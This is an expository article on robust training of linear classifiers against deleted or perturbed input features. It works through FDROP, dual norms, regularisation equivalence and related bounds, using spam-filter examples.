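# Robust learning against deleted or altered input features, and when it equals a norm penalty

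## Linear classifiers and changes to their inputs after training

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of numbers, called features. Training sets a weight for each feature, and the sign of the weighted sum of the features determines the class. The inputs a classifier receives in use often differ from its training data, for example because spammers change their wording, camera pixels die, or a sensor fails. Robust learning prepares for such changes by assuming during training that an adversary will later remove or alter some of the features. It then chooses the weights that perform best under the worst changes the adversary could make.

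Regularisation is an older and much more common precaution, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training objective and involves no adversary. For linear classifiers, regularisation and robust learning are sometimes the same calculation. Whether they are depends on what the adversary may change and by how much, which most of the definitions below specify.

### A filter that depends on one word

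Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, give the example of the word "hurricane", which can be an excellent sign of spam in the training emails but be missing from later spam. Suppose a filter has one feature for "free" and one for "hurricane", each equal to 1 if an email contains the word and 0 otherwise. Training has set the weights to 3 for "free" and 4 for "hurricane", and the constant to −3.5. The filter blocks emails with positive scores, so it blocks an email with both words, which scores 3 + 4 − 3.5 = 3.5. If the spammer drops "free", the score falls to 0.5 and the filter still blocks the email, but dropping "hurricane" instead lowers the score to −0.5 and the email gets through.

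An input x has d features, and its label y is +1 (spam in this example) or −1 (legitimate). The classifier has weights w and a constant b, called the bias. Its score is w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Feature deletion means setting a feature's value to zero after training. A zero means that a word is absent or a pixel is black. Globerson and Roweis acknowledge that a lost feature might behave differently, for instance by taking random values, but they analyse only deletion to zero. In their experiments, the adversary cannot change the bias.

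### Margin, loss and penalty

Training uses the margin, y(w·x + b), to measure how well the classifier does on each example. The margin is the score with its sign flipped for legitimate emails, so a positive margin always means a correct answer. The spam email above has a margin of 3.5 with both words and −0.5 without "hurricane".

Doubling w and b doubles the margin without changing any decision, so the margin is not a distance. Dividing it by the length of w gives the geometric margin, the distance from the input to the boundary between the classes (negative if the input is on the wrong side). The vector w = (3, 4) has length 5, so the email with both words, whose margin is 3.5, is 3.5/5 = 0.7 from the boundary.

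One would like to minimise the number of errors directly, but that count is hard to optimise, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents the usual losses as surrogates for it. Two of them matter here:

- Hinge loss is max(0, 1 − margin). It is zero once the margin reaches 1 and rises in a straight line below that.
- Logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). It falls smoothly as the margin grows and never quite reaches zero, so, as Ren (2024), in *Controling Complexity*, puts it, a larger margin always earns some reward.

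Deleting "hurricane" from the spam email raises the hinge loss from 0 to 1.5 and the logistic loss from about 0.03 to 0.97. Hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the margin is zero or negative, so the summed hinge loss is never less than the number of training errors.

With n training examples, regularised training minimises

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖

over w and b. Here ‖w‖ is some measure of the size of the weights, and the constant λ sets how heavily size counts against fit. The support vector machine (SVM) combines hinge loss with a penalty on the ordinary length of w, usually squared. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, point out that the squared and unsquared penalties give equivalent problems once λ is adjusted. That is convenient, because the results on robustness produce the unsquared kind.

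### The adversary's move

Robust training replaces the ordinary loss by the worst-case loss. Write δᵢ for the change to example i, and call the collection of all changes open to the adversary the uncertainty set, U. The learner then solves

min over w, b of [ max over (δ₁, …, δₙ) in U of Σᵢ loss(yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) ].

The learner picks the w and b that minimize the loss under the most harmful changes in U, which the adversary chooses after seeing w and b. A penalty can be added to the loss, as before. Globerson and Roweis describe the same arrangement as a game between the builder of the classifier and a mechanism that deletes the features whose absence would do the most harm.

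The formula applies changes to the training examples, although nobody has tampered with the training data. The learner has no access to future emails, so it uses altered copies of the present ones instead. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion, which modifies the samples that a finished model receives, from data poisoning, which inserts or modifies samples in the training set. The protection discussed here is against evasion, and against accidents that have the same effect. Xu and colleagues distinguish the two less sharply. They formally add a disturbance to the training samples, but when they explain why regularised classifiers do well on new data, they treat the test samples as a disturbed copy of the training samples. The mathematics is the same on either reading because their uncertainty sets are symmetric.

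A learner could also prepare for random changes instead of the worst ones. In the toy filter, suppose a coin toss decides which of the two words is deleted from the email. The hinge loss is then 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so it averages 1, against a worst case of 1.5. The gap widens as the number of features grows. One of the spam datasets that Globerson and Roweis use has 57 terms, so deleting one at random would remove any particular term with probability 1/57, whereas an adversary would choose the term that matters most. They argue for the worst case because a model of random deletion may be wrong, and the worst case doesn't need one. However, the classifier loses some accuracy by guarding against deletions that may never happen. Globerson and Roweis also limit the adversary to at most K deletions per example, because deleting every feature would leave no information about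 the email.

### Measuring a change: norms and dual norms

Deletion is an all-or-nothing change. Much of the theory deals instead with changes of limited size in any direction, and size depends on the norm one uses to measure it. For a vector v, three norms recur:

- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.
- ℓ2 is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squares.
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries.

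For w = (3, 4), the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 7, 5 and 4. The weights (7, 0) and (3.5, 3.5) have the same ℓ1 norm, 7, so an ℓ1 penalty is equal for both. The second has smaller ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, about 4.95 and 3.5 instead of 7. A penalty on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ therefore favours spreading the weight, which is desirable if any single word might be deleted.

Now let an adversary change one email by any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The margin shifts by y(w·δ), so all that counts is how large w·δ can get. The dual norm answers exactly this:

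‖w‖_* = the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The adversary can always reverse the direction of δ, so the label makes no difference, and the worst margin is y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_*. The norm on the change and the norm on the weights are generally different ones. With w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.5 the adversary's best moves against the spam email are these:

| Norm that limits the change | Most harmful change | Loss of margin | Dual norm of w |
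|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.5, −0.5) | 3.5 | ℓ1 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.3, −0.4) | 2.5 | ℓ2 = 5 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.5) | 2 | ℓ∞ = 4 |

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the adversary can change every feature by the full 0.5, and doing so reduces the email's margin from 3.5 to zero. Under an ℓ1 limit, the total change across all features is capped, and the adversary puts all of it on the feature whose weight is largest in magnitude. *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2024) accordingly associates the ℓ1 norm with sparse attacks, and describes ℓ∞ as the most common choice in the study of adversarial examples. Hölder's inequality bounds w·δ by the product of a norm of δ and the dual norm of w, so no δ can do better than the ones in the table. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

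The same email is still classified correctly under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, with a margin of 1 left, but an ℓ∞ attack of the same nominal size moves it onto the boundary. A claim that a classifier is robust is therefore incomplete without the norm and size of the attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes both in the specification for this reason.

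### One budget for each example, or one for all

The limit ε applies to each example separately, so ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i. This per-example budget is the standard choice in current work on adversarial training. For instance, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies logistic loss when every feature of every example may move by up to a fixed amount. In the notation used here, and without a bias, duality turns the worst-case loss of one example into log(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)). The ℓ1 norm appears, as expected from the table, but it is inside the loss of each example, so this objective differs from the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty.

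A total budget instead limits the sum of the changes, so that ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c. With 1,000 emails and c = 1, the adversary may change a single email by 1, or all of them by 0.001 each. A per-example budget of 1 would let the adversary change all 1,000 emails by 1 at once. Earlier work on robust classification used per-example budgets, which produce what Xu and colleagues call "box-type" sets. They prefer the total budget because they consider it overly conservative to prepare the classifier for the worst case on every example simultaneously. To contain every attack that a total budget of c permits, a per-example budget has to allow each example a change of c, and the changes can then add up to nc.

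The strength of this objection depends on what changes the inputs. Independent measurement noise will rarely push all examples in their worst directions at once, so a per-example budget does look too conservative against noise. But when spammers stop using a word, they change many emails at once in the same direction, and a small total budget would miss most of that change.

There are also budgets between these two. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study linear regression, where the target is a number instead of a class. They let each example i have its own budget tᵢ and cap a norm of the list t₁, …, tₙ. Capping the largest tᵢ gives back the fixed per-example budget. Capping the sum of their squares gives the square-root Lasso, a well-known regularised method, when the ℓ∞ norm measures the changes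 to the inputs. Changing only how examples share the budget can therefore turn adversarial training into a penalised regression.

### Two claims about regularisation

Globerson and Roweis note that people already use regularisation to avoid relying too much on single features, because it spreads the weight more evenly. They consider this "very generic" and unable to give robustness suited to the task. Their alternative, FDROP, is a quadratic program that minimises the worst-case hinge loss when an adversary may delete K features from each example.

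Xu and colleagues seem to contradict them. Xu et al. proved that, if no linear classifier labels the training data without error, minimising the worst-case hinge loss under a total budget c is equivalent to minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus c‖w‖_*. This result implies that an SVM with an ordinary norm penalty is already a robust classifier, even if nobody had an adversary in mind when training it.

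The two adversaries are very different, though, as the toy filter shows. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 training emails are spam containing both words. The other 600 are legitimate, and a few of those also contain both words, so no linear classifier can separate the classes. If "hurricane" now disappears from the spam, each spam email changes by 1 in any of the three norms, so a total budget that covers the event must be at least 400. With the ℓ2 norm and the weights (3, 4), the matching penalty is 400 × 5 = 2,000, but the actual damage is 400 × 1.5 = 600. The penalty is larger because the adversary with the total budget can apply all 400 units to one legitimate email that the filter already gets wrong and raise its score by 2,000, which is impossible for a real email whose features are only 0 or 1.

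Deletion also lacks a symmetry that the theorem of Xu and colleagues requires. Their adversary must be able to push the score equally far in either direction, but someone who can only delete words cannot add any, and so cannot change anything about a word that the email does not contain. Xu and colleagues cite Globerson and Roweis among earlier researchers who did not relate robustness to regularisation, and attribute this partly to how those researchers set up the problem.

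Both claims can therefore be true, and Xu and colleagues nearly concede the older one. They write that standard regularisation in effect assumes a spherical disturbance, equally large in all directions, and that where this assumption is false, a penalty designed around the real disturbance may work better. Globerson and Roweis also keep the standard penalty, as the objective of FDROP includes both the usual ½‖w‖² and the worst-case loss.

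## Solving the feature-deletion problem

FDROP minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ hᵢ(w, b)

over w and b. Here hᵢ(w, b) is the largest hinge loss that the adversary can cause on example i by deleting K of its features, and the constant C sets how heavily these losses count against the size of the weights. Trying every deletion is out of the question: with 57 features and K = 10, each example has about 43 billion of them. Globerson and Roweis avoid this by turning FDROP into an ordinary quadratic program, in which one minimises a quadratic function subject to linear inequalities. They later wrote out the derivation more fully with Teo and Smola, in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008).

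### The most harmful deletion

The margin is a sum, so each feature adds its own amount to it. Call yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ the contribution of feature j to the margin of example i. Deleting the feature removes exactly this contribution and changes nothing else. The adversary therefore does the most harm by deleting the K features with the largest contributions, because swapping any of them for another feature would never take more off the margin. If sᵢ is the sum of the K largest contributions, then

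hᵢ(w, b) = max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + sᵢ).

Contributions depend on the example as well as the weights. Even a word with a large weight contributes nothing to an email that lacks it. A word typical of spam has a negative contribution in a legitimate email, so the adversary would leave it there.

For an example with three features, take x = (1, 1, 1), y = +1 and b = 0, and compare two sets of weights with the same margin:

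| Weights | Margin | Margin after one deletion | Margin after two deletions | Hinge loss after two deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) | 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 |

The ordinary hinge loss is zero for both, but the worst-case loss with K = 2 is lower for the even weights. In this example the usual penalty ½‖w‖² happens to be lower for them too, at 2.67 compared with 4.75 for the uneven weights.

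The penalty and the worst-case loss differ when some features are larger than others. Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1, 1), again with y = +1 and b = 0, and set K = 1 and C = 1. An SVM makes the weights proportional to the features, giving (1/3, 1/6, 1/6). The margin is 1, but two thirds of it comes from the first feature, so deleting that feature leaves only 1/3. The FDROP solution is (0.25, 0.5, 0.5), which gives the largest feature the smallest weight. Each feature then contributes 0.5 to a margin of 1.5, and deleting any one of them leaves a margin of 1.

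FDROP's adversary attacks both classes. In spam filtering, it deletes words that suggest spam from spam emails and words that suggest legitimacy from legitimate ones. A real spammer has no interest in getting legitimate emails blocked. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) models this narrower attacker, who can also only remove feature values but tries to get as many inputs as possible classified into one particular class.

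### Exactly K deletions or up to K

Globerson and Roweis describe an adversary who may delete up to K features, but their formula requires him to delete exactly K. The difference doesn't matter as long as every example has at least K features whose contributions are positive or zero. If an example has fewer, the adversary must also delete features with negative contributions, which were helping him.

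For instance, let w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), y = +1, b = 0 and K = 2. The margin is 1. An adversary who can delete up to two features deletes only the first, which lowers the margin to −1 and raises the hinge loss to 2. An adversary who must delete both lowers the margin only to 0 and raises the hinge loss only to 1, so the formula understates the worst case.

This should rarely happen with text, because most vocabulary words are absent from any given email, and the adversary can use his remaining deletions on those. It is more likely when few feature values are zero and K is a large fraction of d. The fix is to add one inequality per example.

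### From a game to a quadratic program

Let rᵢⱼ = 1 if the adversary deletes feature j from example i, and rᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise. Then sᵢ is the largest value of Σⱼ rᵢⱼyᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ over all choices of rᵢⱼ with Σⱼ rᵢⱼ = K.

The derivation first lets each rᵢⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, as if the adversary could delete part of a feature. This doesn't let the adversary do more harm, because some all-or-nothing deletion is always at least as harmful as any partial one. If a best choice contains fractions, it must contain at least two, since all the rᵢⱼ add up to the whole number K. Shifting deletion from the feature with the smaller contribution to the one with the larger contribution can't reduce the harm, and the shift can continue until one of the two values reaches 0 or 1. Repeating this removes every fraction.

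For fixed weights, finding sᵢ is now a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear. But FDROP also has to minimise over w, and the maximum over r inside that minimisation contains the products rᵢⱼwⱼ of two unknowns. A standard solver can't take the problem in this form, even though the worst-case loss is still convex in w, because it is a maximum of convex functions.

Linear-programming duality removes the products. It replaces the maximisation over r by a minimisation that has the same value:

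sᵢ = the smallest value of Kzᵢ + Σⱼ eᵢⱼ, subject to zᵢ + eᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ and eᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

One can check this without duality theory. The variable zᵢ is a threshold, and eᵢⱼ is the amount by which contribution j exceeds it. Each of the K largest contributions is at most the threshold plus its excess, so their sum is at most Kzᵢ plus the sum of all excesses. The two sides are equal when the threshold is the K-th largest contribution. In the three-feature example with weights (3, 0.5, 0.5) and K = 2, a threshold of 0.5 gives 2 × 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.5, the sum of the two largest contributions. Thresholds of 0 and 1 both give 4.

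Both the weights and the new unknowns now belong to a single minimisation. With ξᵢ for the hinge loss of example i, the complete quadratic program is to minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to these constraints for every i and j:

- ξᵢ ≥ 0
- ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + Kzᵢ + Σⱼ eᵢⱼ
- eᵢⱼ ≥ 0
- zᵢ + eᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ

The solver chooses zᵢ and eᵢⱼ along with the weights. Any choice that makes Kzᵢ + Σⱼ eᵢⱼ larger than sᵢ can only increase the loss, so at the optimum the second constraint uses the true worst case wherever this affects the loss. Adding zᵢ ≥ 0 lets the adversary delete up to K features instead of exactly K. In the example with w = (2, −1), the smallest value of Kzᵢ + Σⱼ eᵢⱼ is 1, at zᵢ = −1, without this constraint and the correct value, 2, with it.

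This program is much larger than an SVM's because it has a variable eᵢⱼ for every feature of every example. It has O(nd) variables, compared with n + d for an SVM. For 100 images of 784 pixels each, there are 78,400 of these eᵢⱼ variables, while the whole SVM problem has 884 variables. Globerson and Roweis consider the program feasible when n and d are both around a thousand, partly because no constraint involves more than O(d) variables. It soon becomes impractical at larger sizes. According to the *Dataset Shift* chapter, each step of an interior-point solver, a standard method for such programs, needs memory that grows with the square of nd and time that grows with its cube.

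### Training points with features partly removed

An SVM also has a dual problem, which has one unknown αᵢ per training example, between 0 and C. Its solution is a weighted sum of the training points:

w = Σᵢ yᵢαᵢxᵢ.

Globerson and Roweis derive the corresponding formula for FDROP. Leaving out the bias, it is

w = Σᵢ yᵢαᵢ xᵢ ∘ (1 − λᵢ),

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each λᵢ is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to K. Every training point therefore enters the solution with K features' worth of its content removed, though the removal may be spread in fractions over more than K features.

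The single point (2, 1, 1) from above shows where the fractions come from. Its dual solution has α = 9/16 and λ = (7/9, 1/9, 1/9). λ shrinks the point to (4/9, 8/9, 8/9), and multiplying by 9/16 gives the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.5). With these weights, all three features contribute equally, so deleting any one of them does the same harm. The entries of λ mix the three deletions, much as a player in a zero-sum game may need to mix several moves.

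SVM users often replace dot products with a kernel, a function that gives the dot product of two inputs after a non-linear transformation. This yields curved boundaries with little extra computation, and it works because the SVM dual uses the training points only through the products xᵢ·xₖ. The FDROP dual contains products of partly deleted points, xᵢ ∘ (1 − λᵢ), so the unknown λᵢ would appear inside the kernel. The *Dataset Shift* chapter says the resulting problem is probably non-convex for most non-linear kernels, and leaves open how to find the global optimum. Ranking features also stops working, because a non-linear score is no longer a sum of separate contributions from each feature.

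### Deleting the same features from every example

A dead pixel, or a word that spammers stop using, disappears from many inputs at once. Globerson and Roweis therefore also consider uniform deletion, in which the adversary picks one set of K features and deletes it from every example. This adversary is weaker than FDROP's, which can make the same deletions but can also delete different features from different examples.

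Uniform deletion is harder to train against, even though its adversary is weaker. The problem is still convex in w, because the worst-case loss is the maximum of several convex functions, one for each set of deleted features. But the most harmful set is hard to find. FDROP handles each example separately, so it only has to rank the features' contributions to that example. Under uniform deletion, the adversary chooses one set for all examples to maximise the sum of their hinge losses, and adding up each feature's contributions across examples can lead to the wrong set.

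Suppose there are three emails and K = 1. The word "prize" contributes 5 to the first email, which has a margin of 6. The word "loan" contributes 1 to each of the other two, which have margins of 1. Deleting "loan" reduces both of those margins to zero and causes a total hinge loss of 2. Deleting "prize" causes no loss, even though its total contribution is larger, because the first email still has a margin of 1. When K is larger, two deletions that cause no loss separately may cause a loss together.

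Globerson and Roweis know of no efficient way to find the worst set except to try every set, which is feasible only when there are few sets. Their experiments often need a K of about 10 or more, so they usually cannot search this way. FDROP therefore guards against a stronger adversary than a dead pixel or an abandoned word requires, at least partly because that adversary is easier to compute.

### A faster solver

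With the original quadratic program, a dataset of 4,000 emails and a vocabulary of 206,908 words would need over 800 million excess variables. In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues avoid these variables by alternating between finding the worst deletions for the current weights w and improving the weights. Finding the worst deletion for an example only requires sorting the features' contributions, which takes O(d log d) time.

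The *Dataset Shift* chapter spells this out for FDROP, using a technique called a bundle method. It relies on a property of convex functions, namely that a plane touching the function at one point never rises above it anywhere else. The slope of the plane is easy to compute here. An example with a positive worst-case loss adds −yᵢxᵢ to the slope, with the K deleted features set to zero, and an example with no loss adds nothing. Each round has the following steps:

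1. Find the worst deletion for every example at the current w, and compute the plane that touches the total worst-case loss there.
2. Minimise ½‖w‖² plus C times the highest of the planes found so far (or zero, where all the planes are negative). The minimiser is the next w.
3. Compare the minimum from step 2, which can't exceed the true optimum, with the real FDROP objective at a w already found, which can't be below it. Stop once the two are close enough.

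On the example x = (2, 1, 1) with K = 1 and C = 1, starting from w = 0, the method finishes after three planes. When deletions are equally harmful, the method picks the feature that comes earlier in the list.

| Round | Feature deleted | New weights | Lower bound | Objective at the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 2 | second | (0.22, 0.44, 0.56) | 0.278 | 0.389 |
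| 3 | third | (0.25, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.281 | 0.281 |

In the first round, the adversary deletes the strongest feature, and the classifier stops using it. The classifier then relies on only two features, so the next deletion hurts it badly. The weights stop changing once training accounts for all three deletions.

Each plane sums the worst deletions over all the training examples, and the small quadratic program in step 2 has one constraint per plane, plus the requirement that the loss be non-negative. Reaching an accuracy of ε takes O(1/ε) rounds, and in practice Globerson, Teo and their co-authors never needed more than a few hundred. The memory and time per round grow linearly with nd. Teo and colleagues also describe an online variant that adjusts the weights after each example.

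The same approach covers changes other than deletion. Teo and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is convex in the classifier for any set of changes available to the adversary, so the method needs only a procedure that finds the worst change for a given classifier. This also holds for classifiers with kernels. The obstacle to using FDROP with a kernel is therefore finding the worst deletion, because sorting no longer finds it.

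In one extension, the adversary multiplies up to K word counts by factors between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. It lowers the counts of words that support the correct class and raises the counts of words that are evidence against it. Setting l = 0 and u = 1 recovers feature deletion, but with at most K deletions instead of exactly K. The adversary still can't insert a new word, because a count of zero stays zero when multiplied.

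*Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) criticises worst-case methods for guarding against a scenario that is very unlikely in practice. It proposes minimising the average loss over random corruptions, and says the computation this requires grows linearly with the number of training examples. The bundle method's computation per round is also linear, so neither approach is clearly faster, and the main disagreement is over how pessimistic to be. The *Dataset Shift* chapter acknowledges that the adversary may be too strong when few features disappear or training data are plentiful. It recommends choosing K by testing several values on held-out data, including K = 0, which reduces FDROP to an SVM. This works only if the held-out data have the same kind of corruption as the inputs the classifier will later receive.

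### Features of unequal value

FDROP counts every deletion equally. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) instead gives each feature j a value vⱼ ≥ 0, representing its importance, and lets the adversary delete any set of features whose values add up to at most K. If every value is 1, K is again the maximum number of deletions. An earlier version with the same title (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) also interprets vⱼ as the cost of obtaining a feature, such as the price of a medical test.

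A high value protects a feature because deleting that feature uses up more of the adversary's allowance. This makes sense if, for example, an engineer can fit more reliable sensors for the most important pixels. It makes less sense for spam, where an informative word is no harder to leave out than an uninformative one.

Let P be the total value of all the features minus K. However the adversary chooses, features worth at least P survive. For a set J of surviving features, write V(J) for its total value. Dekel and colleagues minimise the average loss (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ, with ξᵢ ≥ 0, and require that every example i and every set J the adversary could leave behind satisfy

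yᵢ(b + Σⱼ∈J wⱼxᵢⱼ) ≥ V(J)/P − ξᵢ.

The required margin is 1 if the adversary has used the entire allowance, and it grows in proportion to what is left of the input. Dekel and colleagues want the classifier to be more confident when it has more information. They regard this as natural when features are redundant, which their approach requires anyway. As with the ordinary hinge loss, every mistake adds a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is never below the share of training examples that the adversary can make the classifier get wrong.

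This loss differs from FDROP's even when all values are 1. In the three-feature example with K = 2, P is 1, and the required margins are 3, 2 and 1 with three, two and one features left. The even weights (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) give margins of 4, 2.67 and 1.33, so they incur no loss. With the weights (3, 0.5, 0.5), deleting the first feature leaves a margin of 1, which is 1 short of the required 2. Deleting another feature as well leaves 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the required 1. The loss is therefore 1 and comes from a single deletion, whereas the FDROP loss is 0.5 and comes from two deletions.

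Dekel and colleagues replace the penalty ½‖w‖² with a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, so that no weight may exceed some constant M in absolute value. With M = 2, the weights (3, 0.5, 0.5) are not allowed. They argue that an ℓ2 penalty allows a large weight on one feature if the other weights are small enough to compensate. If one feature equaled the label, an SVM would put most of its weight on that feature. A cap on each weight forces the classifier to use many features.

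### Shrinking the linear program

The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, but it has one constraint for each combination of an example and a set of features the adversary could leave behind. With 57 features of value 1 and K = 10, that is again more than 43 billion constraints per example. Dekel and colleagues reduce the number of constraints in much the same way that Globerson and Roweis derive FDROP.

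Subtracting V(J)/P from both sides of the constraint shows that each surviving feature has a quota of vⱼ/P to meet. The worst set J is the one in which contributions fall furthest short of quotas overall. For fixed weights, finding it is a minimisation over all-or-nothing choices. Dekel and colleagues allow fractional choices and take the dual, which leaves these constraints for every i and j:

- Pgᵢ − Σⱼ qᵢⱼ + yᵢb ≥ −ξᵢ
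- yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ − vⱼ/P ≥ gᵢvⱼ − qᵢⱼ
- gᵢ, qᵢⱼ and ξᵢ are at least 0, and |wⱼ| ≤ M

The new variables gᵢ and qᵢⱼ serve the same purpose as the threshold and the excesses in FDROP. The program has O(nd) variables and O(nd) constraints.

If every value is 0 or 1 and K is a whole number, the smaller program is exact, for the same reason that FDROP's adversary gains nothing from deleting fractions of features. The argument can fail for other values. Suppose two features have value 2 each and K = 3. A real adversary can delete only one of them, leaving one unit of the allowance unused, but an adversary who can delete fractions can also delete half of the other. The smaller program then protects against more than the real adversary can do. This makes it conservative, since its solution still satisfies all the original constraints and its optimal loss is never lower than the true optimum.

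Dekel and colleagues prove that the two optimal losses differ by at most M if the training inputs have norm at most 1. In each example, at most one feature needs a fraction, and under these limits a single feature contributes at most M. In Dekel and Shamir's earlier version, where a parameter γ scales the required margin, the difference is at most M/γ. The usefulness of the bound depends on M, since a loss of 1 already amounts to a mistake. A small M can be enough with hundreds of redundant features, because the quotas are tiny, but with few features M may have to be near 1 or above, which makes the guarantee weak.

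General-purpose solvers handle even the smaller program poorly, so Dekel and colleagues wrote their own interior-point solver. It exploits the structure of the constraints, which are linked across examples only through w and b. In practice it runs in O(nd²) time and needs O(nd) memory; ignoring part of this structure would raise the time to O(nd³). Running it on the MNIST handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image, still required a server with 16 gigabytes of memory. Because its running time grows with the square of d, it is too slow for vocabularies of 200,000 words.

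### A Perceptron with capped weights

For larger problems, Dekel and colleagues adapt the Perceptron, an algorithm that corrects the weights after looking at each example in turn. All weights start at zero. For each example, the adversary deletes the permitted set of features that causes the largest loss, measured as in the linear program. If the loss is zero, the weights don't change. Otherwise, each surviving feature's weight changes to wⱼ + τyᵢxᵢⱼ, clipped to the range [−M, M], and the bias changes in the same way by τyᵢ. The step size is τ = M√((d + 1)/(2n)). The final classifier uses the average of the weights over all steps.

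The deleted features keep their old weights. The adversary tends to delete the features that contribute most, so the corrections go to the others and the weight spreads out. The algorithm needs only one pass through the data, and its memory use doesn't grow with the number of examples.

Dekel and colleagues also bound how far this shortcut can fall behind. If the absolute feature values of each input sum to at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected worst-case loss on new data exceeds that of the best classifier within the caps by at most

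(3M + φ)√(2(d + 1 + ln(2/δ))/n),

where φ is the total value of all the features divided by P. For 57 features of value 1, K = 10, n = 4,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.74. That is large on a scale where a loss of 1 means a mistake. The bound does show that the gap closes as n grows, but at such sizes it can't predict how well the algorithm will do.

### What the guarantee for new examples covers

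Low worst-case loss on the training data doesn't by itself ensure low error on new inputs. Dekel and colleagues point out that Globerson and Roweis do not address this, and use PAC-Bayesian analysis to prove an error bound for their own linear program. PAC-Bayesian analysis bounds the error of a classifier drawn at random from a distribution, and the bound gets looser the further that distribution is from one fixed before training.

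Choose a number κ > 0, and let ℓ be the share of training examples on which some permitted deletion leaves a margin below κV(J)/P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the adversary can cause a mistake on a new example is at most

ℓ + √(2ℓβ/(n − 1)) + 2β/(n − 1), where β = ln(n/δ) + Σⱼ ln max(4PM/(κvⱼ), 1).

This guarantee holds for all weights within the cap M at once, including those that training selects. The adversary may know the classifier completely and choose different deletions for each input, but he must stay within the limit K. Before deletion, new examples must come from the same distribution as the training examples, so the guarantee doesn't cover spam on new subjects with a new vocabulary. The proof also assumes that no feature exceeds 1 in absolute value, that b = 0 and that every vⱼ is positive. Dekel and colleagues note that the bias and the values could be treated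 more generally with more work.

The reasoning behind the bound also explains the choice of the ℓ∞ norm. Changing each weight by a small amount proportional to vⱼ shifts the margin by at most a fixed fraction of V(J)/P, whichever features survive. Replacing w with weights drawn at random from a small box around it therefore changes the margin little. The sum of logarithms in β compares the size of that box with that of the larger box of all weights between −M and M. Both regions are boxes because the ℓ∞ norm caps each weight separately, which makes their sizes easy to compare.

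With 57 features of value 1, K = 10, n = 4,000, M = 0.1, κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is about 179. If every training example meets the required margin, the adversary's success rate on new examples is at most 9%. If 10% fall short, the bound rises to 28%. These bounds are useful, but β grows with the number of features. When all values are 1, a classifier can meet the required margin on an example only if PM is at least κ, so each feature adds at least ln 4, or about 1.39, to β. As a result, the bound in the form given above exceeds 100% unless there are at least 2.8 times as many training examples as features. With a vocabulary of 206,908 words, getting the bound below 100% would take more than 570,000 emails.

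Dekel and colleagues extend the guarantee to features that turn into noise instead of zero. They assume that the adversary picks up to K features, all of value 1, and that independent random noise between −1 and 1 with mean zero replaces them. The noise in different features partly cancels out, so with probability at least 1 − ε it lowers the margin by no more than M√(2K ln(1/ε)). For K = 50 and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 17M, while 50 corrupted features that all reduce the margin could lower it by 50M. If the features are redundant enough, the combined contribution of the intact ones grows in proportion to d, but the noise grows only with the square root of K. With enough such features, a classifier trained against deletion of up to K features can also withstand random corruption of that many.

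## Proof that a perturbation budget acts as a norm penalty

FDROP needs a quadratic program because the harm from deleting a word depends on which emails contain it. The calculation is much simpler for an adversary who can change the features in any direction, up to a limit on the size of the change. The most this adversary can reduce a margin is the limit multiplied by a norm of the weights, which is the same for every email.

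### A budget for one example

Take an example x with margin m = y(w·x + b), and let the adversary add any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If the loss never rises as the margin grows, which is true of both hinge loss and logistic loss, then

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = loss(m − ε‖w‖_*).

Adding δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). By the definition of the dual norm, w·δ lies between −ε‖w‖_* and ε‖w‖_*, and the adversary can reach both ends. The smallest possible margin is therefore m − ε‖w‖_*, and the loss is largest there.

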